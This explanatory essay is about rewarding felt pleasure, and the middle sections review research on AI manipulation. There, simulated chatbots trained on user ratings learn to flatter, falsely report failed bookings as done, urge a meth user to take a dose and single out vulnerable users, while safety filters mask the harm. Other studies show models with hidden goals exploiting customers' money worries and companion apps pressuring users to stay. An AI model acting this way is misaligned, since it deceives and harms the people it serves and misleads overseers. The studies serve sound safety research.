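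### Closed-loop stimulation for depression

In closed-loop stimulation, a device delivers current only when it detects a particular pattern of brain activity. *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes its use in a 36-year-old woman whom drugs and electroconvulsive therapy had not helped.

The team recorded from ten temporary electrodes for ten days while she rated her symptoms. Her symptoms were worst when fast activity was strong in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and stimulating a reward-related area relieved them. The team then implanted a permanent device with one lead in each of the two areas. Whenever activity in the amygdala crossed a threshold, the device sent six seconds of current at 1 milliamp to the reward-related area.

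The morning after a patient named Sarah had her brain implant turned on, her rating of her own depression fell from 77 to 23 out of 100. Her score on a standard clinical scale dropped from 33 to 14 in 12 days and, some months later, below 10, which counts as remission. The Swaddle's *Brain Implant Offers Hope For Treatment‑Resistant Depression* quotes her as saying that the old thoughts "still come up, but it's just…poof…the cycle stops."

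This was one patient, who knew she was being treated, and the clinicians sometimes knew which settings they were testing. These limits matter because two controlled trials of constant stimulation had failed. Krystal, Chang and colleagues summarise those trials in *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*. In each, 20 per cent of treated patients responded, compared with 14 and 17 per cent of those who received sham treatment.

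The same UCSF group is running a larger trial. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (2025) describes its blinded stage, which compares current triggered by the brain signal with current on a fixed schedule, among other conditions. The trial was still recruiting in August 2026, according to a copy of its registry entry, *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression*.

Other results since 2021 are encouraging but mostly uncontrolled. In *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* (2025), half of 26 patients responded to stimulation that included the nucleus accumbens, and 35 per cent went into remission, but everyone knew the current was on. Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg (2025), in *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression*, cite a pooled analysis in which about half of 275 patients responded long term, though no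 regulator had approved the treatment. In November 2026 a team at Zhejiang University in China announced that a closed-loop implant had put five of six patients into remission. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) notes that the study had no control group and no published paper.

### Morphine as an action

Reinforcement learning for pain relief comes closer to Joan's tea, because the drug is the agent's action and the patient's reported feeling enters the reward. Lopez-Martinez, Eschenfeldt and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Critical Care Pain Management with Morphine*, trained an agent on records from 6,843 hospital admissions. Each hour it could recommend no morphine or one of 13 dose ranges, the highest being more than 20 milligrams. Its reward was

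reward = ⅓ × pain score + ⅓ × heart score + ⅓ × breathing score

The pain score runs from 1 for no pain to −1 for the worst. The heart rate score is close to 1 at 60 to 100 beats a minute, and the breathing score is close to 1 at 12 to 20 breaths a minute. Both fall to about −1 outside those ranges.

The breathing score in this formula is already −0.96 at 8 breaths a minute, so it can hardly fall any further. A drop from 8 breaths to 4, which is life-threatening, lowers the agent's reward by only about 0.01, while reducing pain by one point out of ten raises it by 0.07. An agent that causes both changes therefore gets a higher reward for that hour than one that causes neither.

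No patient received the agent's doses. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues compared its recommendations with doctors' decisions and found that it recommended morphine in 99 per cent of the hours when doctors had given it. This is weak evidence that the agent agreed with doctors, because an agent that recommended morphine every hour would score 100 per cent. Doctors gave morphine in only 5.8 per cent of hours, while the agent favoured more continuous dosing.

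In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) tested what happens when the reward leaves out survival. They used records of 47,144 intensive care stays and let their agents recommend doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative. One agent's reward counted only pain. The other agent's reward also included a penalty if the patient died by 30 days after discharge. This penalty was ten times as large as the penalty for a whole stay at the worst pain, so before discounting, the second agent would still accept a rise of up to ten percentage points in the risk of death to spare a patient such a stay.

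The researchers then found that patients whose doctors had given doses closer to the pain-only agent's recommendations reported less pain but died more often (a correlation of 0.119). Patients whose doses were closer to the second agent's recommendations reported less pain and died less often (−0.316). For patients with many illnesses, the pain-only agent recommended more opioids and less of the sedative propofol, while the second agent did the reverse.

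These correlations are modest and probably partly reflect how sick the patients already were. The pain-only agent tended to recommend the doses that doctors typically give to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die whatever the dose. Romero-Hernández and Camara call their findings preliminary and do not claim that the doses caused the deaths. But nothing in the pain-only agent's reward discouraged a dose that endangered the patient, as long as the recorded pain went down.

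### How treatment limits the machine

The reward did little to keep these systems safe. Scangos and colleagues' device had no reward to maximise, since it followed a fixed rule and doctors chose the threshold. It detected the pattern 468 times on an average day, but the team capped it at 300 bursts a day, or 30 minutes of current, to protect the patient's sleep. They also set the current too low for her to feel. During testing, she had found stimulation at the chosen site pleasurable and energising, but stronger current made her symptoms worse on some trials. An agent trained to maximise her pleasure at each moment might have started with the settings she enjoyed most.

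The morphine agents only made recommendations, and both research teams want doctors to keep the final decision. Training also penalised Romero-Hernández and Camara's two agents for straying far from what doctors had done.

Treating an illness also gives the machine a stopping point. The implant does nothing while the brain signal stays below the threshold, and once a patient's pain is gone, the morphine agent has none left to remove. This protection is limited, because an agent that plans ahead can also gain by giving a dose today to prevent pain tomorrow. An agent rewarded for producing pleasure has no such stopping point until the person feels as much pleasure as they can.

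Synofzik's patient and the neurologist had agreed to set his stimulator at three volts, which kept both his anxiety and his happiness at ordinary levels. The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a little happier in the weeks ahead. Synofzik refused, and the patient eventually accepted the refusal. Doctors have described another OCD patient who was happy with her stimulator even though it had not reduced her symptoms, so she and the doctors judged its success differently.

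A doctor can defend a refusal like Synofzik's by citing the risk of mania or by saying that medicine treats illness and does not supply happiness. Joan's companion could cite only the risk of mania, and only if the mania later made her feel worse. If four volts had kept the man at 10 out of 10 for years without harm, a hedonic reward would have favoured granting his request to turn up the current.

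## Have AI systems trained on people's reactions learned to manipulate them?

They have in simulations. Language models trained on ratings from simulated users learned to flatter, lie and encourage drug use, and some did so mainly with the users who would reward them for it. The closest real case is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025. Training on users' ratings had probably helped make the model flatter people. Both cases involve deliberate ratings rather than measured reactions such as smiles or heartbeats.

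### Thumbs up from a simulated patient

User ratings are free and reflect what customers like, so companies have good reasons to train chatbots on them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training can do in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Carroll also led the paper about Bob, the man whom a recommender system turned into a conspiracy theorist.

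The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta whose safety training made nearly all its replies harmless at first. Another language model played the user and rated each reply by giving a probability for every score from 1 to 10. The researchers then took the weighted average. For example, a reply would get 7.7 if the simulated user put 50 per cent on 7, 30 per cent on 8 and 20 per cent on 9.

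In each round, the top-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the bottom-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Training made the chatbot more likely to write replies like the popular ones and less likely to write ones like the unpopular ones, and the cycle repeated. Nobody suggested tricks to the chatbot, so it could find them only through random variation in its replies.

The researchers wrote four kinds of conversation. In the therapy conversations, simulated users described a strong urge to drink, gamble, steal or hit someone, and rated the chatbot highly if it supported them. One user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, asked whether she could take medication from work and sell it. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

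The booking conversations tested the chatbot's honesty. A user wanted to book a flight or a restaurant table, but the booking tool failed with an error that only the chatbot could see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead acted as if it had never tried to book, or asked whether the trip was really a good idea.

In the advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. In the political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

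These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. Problematic behaviour also rose sharply in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Each conversation had only one or two turns to optimise, so the chatbots did not need a long-term plan. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. This fits the earlier point that a simple learner finds flattery long before a ten-day scheme.

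The experiment shows that safety training quickly failed to prevent harmful behaviour once the ratings favoured it, but it can't show how often such behaviour would arise with real users. The booking tool always failed, and Williams and colleagues call the advice conversations unrealistic because real smokers don't reliably reward whoever failed to warn them.

### Singling out vulnerable users

Most people who ask a therapist for help with gambling would not give a top rating to one who told them to gamble. The researchers therefore split the simulated patients into a vulnerable group, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and a larger group, who rewarded good advice. Short notes about each patient, like the memory some chatbots keep, described the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

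Even when only 2 per cent of patients were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to treat everyone else properly. Some invented ratings show why. Suppose vulnerable patients give 9 for encouragement and 5 for good advice, while the others give 2 and 7. The average ratings are then

good advice for everyone: 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 7 = 6.96

encouragement for everyone: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14

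encouragement for the vulnerable only: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 7 = 7.04

Targeting has the highest average rating, but by only 0.08 points, so a developer watching the average would hardly notice the change. Given these ratings, encouraging a patient raises the chatbot's expected rating whenever the patient is more than about 56 per cent likely to be vulnerable.

The chatbot learned to target vulnerable patients even when its notes did not describe them as gullible. In one version, the only sign that a patient was vulnerable was a preference for red over blue, and the chatbot learned to encourage the patients who preferred red. In another, all patients opened with identical messages, and the chatbot had to infer from the conversation who was vulnerable. It gave harmful replies to 75 per cent of the vulnerable patients and 20 per cent of the others.

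Williams and colleagues asked one of the trained models to write out its reasoning before replying to Pedro, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine who feared losing his job. The model told him to take a small dose when notes about him said he was dependent on the chatbot, but urged him not to when they said he was open to other ways of managing stress. In its reasoning before the harmful reply, the model wrote that the drug would help him feel worthy and that agreeing with him would keep him coming back.

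That last remark looks like a motive, but the instructions had pressed the model hard to explain itself, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. The researchers found that in its reasoning the model nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, even though the training included no written reasoning. They compare this to motivated reasoning in people.

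Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering" because the chatbot exploited a flaw in how users give ratings and did not alter the users themselves. In Joan's house, the equivalent would be flattering her into a smile.

### Fixes that hid the problem

The researchers mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the chatbots' scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so they looked safer than they were.

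Those tests were poor at finding the problem. One gives the model a quiz question with a user's guess at the answer, and checks whether the model agrees when the guess is wrong. A chatbot that had learned to mislead 2 per cent of its patients scored the same on this test as it had before training, probably because none of the users in the test resemble those patients.

The researchers also used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. In other versions, the filter applied a written set of principles, graded harm on a five-point scale, or turned harmful conversations into examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

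With filtering, the chatbot in the booking conversations stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and started talking users out of booking. This passed the filter, even though the filter's input included the error message and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. Users would eventually have found out about the false bookings, but someone talked out of a trip may never learn that the tool failed.

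In the therapy and political conversations, the filter did remove most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar but more general problem. Developers can train models to give true answers, but if the training misses some deceptive answers, it can reward deception that is harder to detect.

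All these experiments used simulated users. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly retraining a chatbot on real people's ratings would have been expensive and perhaps unethical. They point to an experiment with human evaluators that Jiaxin Wen and others ran at about the same time. In that experiment, training on human feedback led models to mislead the evaluators about factual and programming questions, where the stakes were lower than in the therapy conversations.

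### Manipulation by instruction

A chatbot may also manipulate people because someone has told it to, without any new training. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested 15 language models as customer-service assistants. The researchers first recorded which of two options each model recommended without special instructions, then told it to steer customers towards the other one.

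In one example, an airline customer says money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts without the hidden goal, but when it had that goal, it cited the customer's money worries as a reason to take the voucher.

Of the 15 models, all but GPT-6.1-sol pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do so. GPT-6.1-sol pushed it in at most 2.1 per cent of replies. To check that the models were responding to the vulnerability, Jiang and colleagues compared each message with a version in which the customer said the opposite, such as that money was no issue. Among the nine open models, the goal raised exploitation of money worries by 10.4 percentage points more than it raised exploitation of the opposite statement. For distress, the difference was 6.7 points. The models didn't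 take extra advantage of customers who said they knew little or had nobody to talk to.

The models weren't rewarded in this test, so it can't show how training on people's reactions affects them. It does suggest that many models can already use a weakness that a customer discloses, so they would have less to learn from such training. The customers' messages were artificial, and Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether a real customer would have taken the voucher.

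Other researchers have measured effects on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the United States, Britain and India on advice about public policy, finance and health. It separates how often a model uses manipulative tactics from how much it changes what people believe and do. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of 10,101 people in which the frequency of manipulative tactics did not reliably predict the change in beliefs and behavior. They also cite an experiment in which GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective increased people's odds of choosing the worse option by a factor of five to eight. Participants still rated these advisers as helpful, so a company that used those ratings as reward would have reinforced the bad advice.

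### The GPT-4o update

That risk became real on a large scale in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

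OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, covering things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some invented scores show how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from users, while a flattering reply gets 0.5 and 0.9:

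| Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 50 per cent | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Neither reply has changed, but flattery wins once user ratings count for more than about 43 per cent of the total.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. It did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests required before release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because a small number of users had tried it and seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal used in training. The preschool tutor's designers had a similar problem when they used one program both to reward the robot and to judge its success.

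This is the best public evidence that training on real people's reactions can go wrong in a product, but OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says several changes, including how the model used its memory of users, may have contributed. It doesn't report a comparison with the same update without the ratings. OpenAI also doesn't say that the model singled out vulnerable people, which is the most worrying result in the simulations.

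In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Hibbard also turned to long-term satisfaction, but an AI can raise that too, by making people easier to satisfy. OpenAI also promised to let its staff's judgment of a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good, and this safeguard doesn't have the same weakness.

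### When users try to say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and most of them earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app.

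| App | Replies that used emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4 per cent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies hinted at a secret, pleaded that the chatbot would suffer, or described physically holding the user back. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics.

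The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. On average, people who got a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. Those whose chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them stayed another 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. All five tactics kept people longer than the polite farewell did.

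Curiosity explained the effect of the hinted secret, and anger explained part of the extra messages after all the tactics, but enjoyment explained none of them. Among 250 people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. An agent rewarded for time spent would learn these tactics, but an accurate measure of pleasure wouldn't reward them. An agent that judged mood from text might still learn them, because 43 per cent of those 250 people replied politely, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

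The audit doesn't show that the apps learned this behaviour from rewards. Their makers could have written it into the characters, or the language models could have picked it up from fiction. Williams and colleagues note that Chai Research has published work on training chatbots for engagement, and suspect that such training may have contributed to the suicide of a man who had talked to a chatbot on its app. Yet Chai used the least emotional pressure of the five apps that used any. This comparison is weak evidence, because the other companies may also train on engagement without saying so and De Freitas and colleagues tested only goodbyes, but it doesn't support a simple link between training for engagement and pressuring users to stay.

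### Heavy users a year later

If companion chatbots keep people talking longer than is good for them, their heaviest users might end up worse off. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those who did reported somewhat lower well-being.

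Less time spent with other people accounted for most of the link. Users whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and each standard deviation of time with others was associated with about 0.15 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a loss in well-being of about 0.03 standard deviations, which is close to the 0.02 that Zhang and colleagues report and too small to notice in any one person.

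The direction of the effect is uncertain as well. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so people who already had less company may have turned to the chatbot. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not take the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

Other findings are mixed. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness, but longer sessions were associated with more problematic use, which was associated with loneliness. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites longitudinal experimental work in which heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. It also cites a study that found more signs of distress in companion users' social media posts, though users in interviews described feeling validated and practising social skills. *How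 AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) cautions that heavy use alone cannot explain such outcomes, and notes that even short-term use can reduce loneliness.

None of these studies compares a chatbot trained on users' reactions with one that wasn't, so we can't attribute their findings to the reward. They can still suggest that heavy use is a bad sign, which matters if time spent is used as a measure of happiness.

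### A chatbot with secret access to the pulse

The only study here that used bodily signals did not train an AI system. In *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026), Wei, Qu and colleagues asked 24 people to argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual reality headset that could record heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations of six to eight minutes about opinions they held, and the chatbot, based on GPT-4 Turbo, took the opposite side.

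In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received figures showing how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during their last turn. Its instructions told it to guess the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only after their second conversation. By then, each had had one conversation with hidden sensing and one without.

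While the sensing was hidden, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals (3.75 against 2.33). The average gap could plausibly be from 0.66 to 2.17 points. After people were told about the sensing, the gap shrank to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance.

Participants' opinions also shifted towards the chatbot's view more often with the signals, in 25 of 47 conversations compared with 12 of 46 without. These counts cover conversations both before and after participants knew about the sensing. Learning about it made no clear difference to the shifts. One participant said that even after being told, they couldn't really tell what the chatbot was doing with the signals.

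The study can't show that the chatbot read people's feelings and played on them. The conversations without signals also lacked the instruction to guess the person's state and adapt, so the instruction may explain part of the difference. In an earlier check using a few people's recorded remarks, judges saw replies adapted to emotion in 99.6 per cent of cases when the chatbot had both signals and instruction, against 15.1 per cent with the instruction alone. That supports a role for the signals, but the judges rated how the replies looked, not whether the guesses about emotion were right. Feeding the chatbot someone else's heartbeat would be a better test.

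The chatbot may have become more persuasive simply by sounding more certain. It asked a question in 68 per cent of its replies with the signals and 92 per cent without them. The sample was small and came from a university, each person chose different topics, and nobody measured whether the changes of opinion lasted.

The chatbot received the signals as information in its instructions. It wasn't rewarded for making a heart beat faster or a pupil widen, and it didn't learn from one conversation to the next. When it had the signals, people didn't report more pleasant feelings, and their negative feelings were slightly stronger.

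Neither these studies nor the earlier experiments with pulse sensors and EEG caps show an agent that learned to fake or induce a bodily signal in a real person to earn reward. The joke-telling robot learned from real smiles, but it could only choose among prepared jokes, sounds and grimaces. To show that an agent can learn this, researchers would have to let one with much more freedom learn from living people's bodies, and the cost and ethical objections that kept Williams and colleagues to simulated users would apply even more strongly. A company that retrains its chatbot on customers' ratings is already running a version of that experiment, but outsiders learn the results only if the company reports them, as OpenAI did.

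## What does the experience machine show about rewarding felt pleasure?

The experience machine gives a reason, though not a decisive one, to doubt that an agent would serve people well by making them feel as good as possible. Robert Nozick devised the thought experiment to challenge the idea that only experience matters in a life. Most philosophers thought it refuted hedonism until about 2010, when survey experiments began to show how much people's answers depend on how the story is told. A weaker version of the challenge survives, and it applies to Joan's companion robot, which could produce pleasure in her directly without asking her first.

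### The tank

In "The Experience Machine," a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines scientists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. In fact you are floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You pick two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. While inside, you believe everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out and look after them. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and he expects you to refuse.

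Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug in. First, people want to do things, and often they want the experience of doing something only because they want to do it. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and Nozick thinks that after years in the tank there is no fact about whether someone is brave, kind or witty. He calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine confines people to a world that other people made up, while many hope for contact with something deeper. He thinks this explains why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a way to a deeper reality.

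For each reason, Nozick imagines a better machine. A transformation machine would turn you into the sort of person you wanted to be, and he is sure nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine. A result machine would have whatever effect on the world you would have had. He still finds these machines disturbing because they live people's lives for them, and he suggests that we want to live our own lives in contact with reality.

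In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick objects to adding up pleasure at all. He imagines two lives with the same total happiness, one steadily improving and one steadily getting worse, and says most of us would choose the improving one, even if it meant giving up some happiness. An agent that discounts the future would choose the declining one. Suppose the improving life contains 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units of pleasure in five successive decades and the declining life contains the same amounts in reverse, so that both total 30. If the agent weights each decade at 0.9 times the one before, it values the improving life at about 22.9 and the declining one at about 26.3. A hedonist could answer Nozick that decline brings regret, and that if the two totals are equal, they already include that regret.

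### The argument in steps

The case against hedonism runs as follows:

1. If only experience matters to how well a person's life goes, nobody has a reason, for their own sake, to refuse the machine.
2. People do have such a reason.
3. So something besides experience matters to how well a person's life goes.

The experience machine argument threatens every theory on which only states of mind matter, whether or not the theory singles out pleasure. Most of the dispute is over whether people have a reason to refuse to enter the machine.

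The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites a study in which 84 per cent of participants would not plug in, and another, with a shorter version of the story, in which 71 per cent would not. These refusals can support the argument against hedonism, but a majority preference doesn't settle what is valuable. Most people want wealth, for example, yet someone indifferent to wealth isn't making a mistake. The encyclopedia therefore treats the refusals as evidence that needs explaining. Anti-hedonists explain them by saying that contact with reality is good for people in itself, and their argument loses its force if there is a better explanation.

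Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, thinks Nozick's wording hides this gap. When Nozick says something "matters" to us, he may mean that we care about it or that it is good for us. It can matter to me whether it rains today without the rain making my life better.

Bramble (2016) replies in *The Experience Machine* that Nozick never argued from what people want to what is good for them. On his reading, the question about plugging in is meant to make readers notice that the machine would not be best for a person. Nozick supports this reading when he writes that contact with reality is important whether or not anyone desires it. This protects the argument from Silverstein's complaint but leaves it resting on an intuition with no further support, so the source of that intuition matters a great deal.

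### An operator and a businessman

Silverstein points out that a year before Nozick's book, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart published a similar thought experiment that didn't involve a tank, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. Smart had read about rats that pressed levers for brain stimulation, and he imagined a person with several electrodes in the skull, one for the pleasure of eating, one for drinking and one for sex, who spends the day working the switches.

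Even Smart, a utilitarian with hedonist sympathies, didn't want the electrode operator's life. He suggested that calling someone happy partly expresses approval of the way they are contented, so we might grant that the operator is contented and still hesitate to call him happy. That would explain why Hibbard was confident that people would not see "life satisfaction" in somebody whose pleasure centres were permanently on. It would also mean that a decoder trained on what people call happiness would learn some of their values along with the feeling, while one trained on valence would not.

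The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives an example that needs no technology. A businessman dies content, believing that his family loved him and his colleagues respected him, when they were all deceiving him for their own gain. Another man has exactly the same experiences but really is loved. Hedonism implies that the two lives were equally good for the men who lived them. Nozick describes a similar life, in which the critics only pretend to admire someone's art and the apparently faithful partner has affairs, and says that few of us would want it for our children. The deceived person enjoys thinking that he is loved because he takes it to be true.

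The businessman's case involves no electrodes, so fear of them can't explain anyone's reaction to it. It is also the easiest of the three cases for an agent to bring about. The trained chatbots that told users their failed bookings had gone through were already giving people small pleasures that depended on a falsehood.

### People who are already inside

In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed asking people whether they would leave an experience machine they were already in, rather than whether they would enter one. People who value reality should want to leave, while those who only prefer what they are used to, a tendency known as status quo bias, should want to stay.

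Felipe De Brigard put this to students for a paper published in 2010. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a stranger apologises for a mix-up and explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program. The students had to say whether they wanted to be unplugged. With no information about the life outside, 54 per cent chose reality. That fell to 13 per cent when they were told they were really in a maximum security prison, and was 50 per cent when they were told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

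The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the 13 per cent who would leave the machine with the large majorities who refuse to enter Nozick's. That comparison exaggerates the bias, because the 13 per cent would have been leaving for prison. De Brigard had only 24 students in each group, so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student, and he never gave his students Nozick's original story. The fairest comparison is between the 84 per cent who would stay out of the machine and the 54 per cent who would come out of it. The gap is still 30 points, and the even split over Monaco is hard to explain if people put much weight on reality, since life there was both real and pleasant.

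De Brigard's cases reverse the bias instead of removing it, because the life his students already know is the one in the machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove it. His participants, also students, read about a stranger called Boris who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other for good, and won't remember choosing. When asked what was best for Boris himself, 55 per cent chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent who would have entered Nozick's.

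Weijers changed Nozick's story in stages. Removing distractions raised support for the machine by 16 points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and giving the stranger a past in both worlds added another 12. Distractions are a problem, since about a third of the people in Weijers's data who refused Nozick's machine had ignored the rules of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down.

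Philosophers are no better at following those rules. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Guido Löhr found such lapses among 46 per cent of the philosophers who preferred reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople across versions of the story. So we can't dismiss the surveys on the ground that experts know better.

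### Is it a bias to want your own family?

Another critic, Basil Smith, argued that De Brigard's students may have had good reasons to stay in the machine, because leaving would have meant losing everyone they knew. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) tested this idea on American online workers. The machine in its story supplied more enjoyable experiences, including the company of improved versions of the user's favourite people. Of 140 participants, 42 per cent thought they should accept a permanent place. A second group of 101 people read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already moved into their own machines and would never be in contact again. In this group, 68 per cent would accept.

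Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, concludes that Nozick overrated reality and that people matter more. That seems right, but it is a problem for hedonists. In both versions, the machine offered the experience of seeing one's family, along with more enjoyment. The 26-point gap between the two groups apparently reflects people who would give up pleasure to keep their actual relatives instead of convincing copies, though some may not have followed Weijers's instruction to ignore the effect on their families. People who want their real relatives want something outside their own heads, and a theory on which only experience counts can't give weight to that any more than to reality in general.

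De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still explains refusals to enter the experience machine by status quo bias and risk aversion, and points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. But Second Life users know they are in a virtual world and spend their time there with other real people, so they have most of what people who refuse the machine want to keep.

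### Can hedonists explain the intuition away?

Status quo bias may explain why people refuse to plug into the experience machine, but not why a life inside it seems bad for the person living it. Some hedonists have therefore tried to show that it would seem bad even if hedonism were true.

Silverstein, as Bramble summarises him, argues that our intuitions about well-being follow our desires, which are shaped by experience. Wanting to keep track of reality usually leads to happiness, so that desire grows stronger. Chasing happiness directly usually fails, so the desire for happiness grows weaker. We therefore have intuitions against hedonism because the desires behind them made us happy. Roger Crisp offers an evolutionary version, in which early humans who cared about honesty were harder to deceive, and those who cared about real accomplishment became better hunters and won food and status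 from the group.

Sharon Hewitt argues more generally that we can't simply infer from these judgments what is intrinsically valuable, because we form them before we reflect, and reflecting on them afterwards doesn't reveal their sources.

Bramble asks how a desire for reality would make us feel that reality is good for other people too. He says he finds Nozick's judgment compelling, although he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. His best question is which intuitions about well-being would survive if a useful origin discredited them. Evolution also gave us our liking for pleasure, which steered our ancestors towards food and mates. If a useful origin discredits the intuition about the machine, the hedonist has to explain why it doesn't discredit the intuition that pleasure is good.

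Fred Feldman responds by changing hedonism. On his truth-adjusted version, pleasure taken in something true adds more to a life than the same pleasure taken in something false. If false pleasures counted for half, a life at 0.95 in the machine would be worth 0.475, less than a real life at 0.70. This preserves the judgment that the real life is better than life in the tank, but an agent following Feldman's rule would need to know whether the things that please Joan are true, and it couldn't learn that from her face or pulse.

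### Two lives that feel the same

Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, thinks the machine gives some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't rule it out. He would have us compare two lives that are identical from the inside, one real and one in the machine, and ask which is better for the person living it, rather than ask people whether they would plug in. Nobody has to move from one life to the other, so status quo bias should affect the answers less.

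Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that Weijers made Boris's machine life much more fun than his real one, so someone who valued reality, but valued pleasure more, could have picked the machine. Rowland ran a survey with the story rewritten so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

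The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this study severely flawed because it gave participants no option to say that the two lives were equally good. Rowland's answer is that only one of the 73 participants, when explaining their choice, said that it made no difference. If many had thought so, they should also have split roughly evenly between the boxes.

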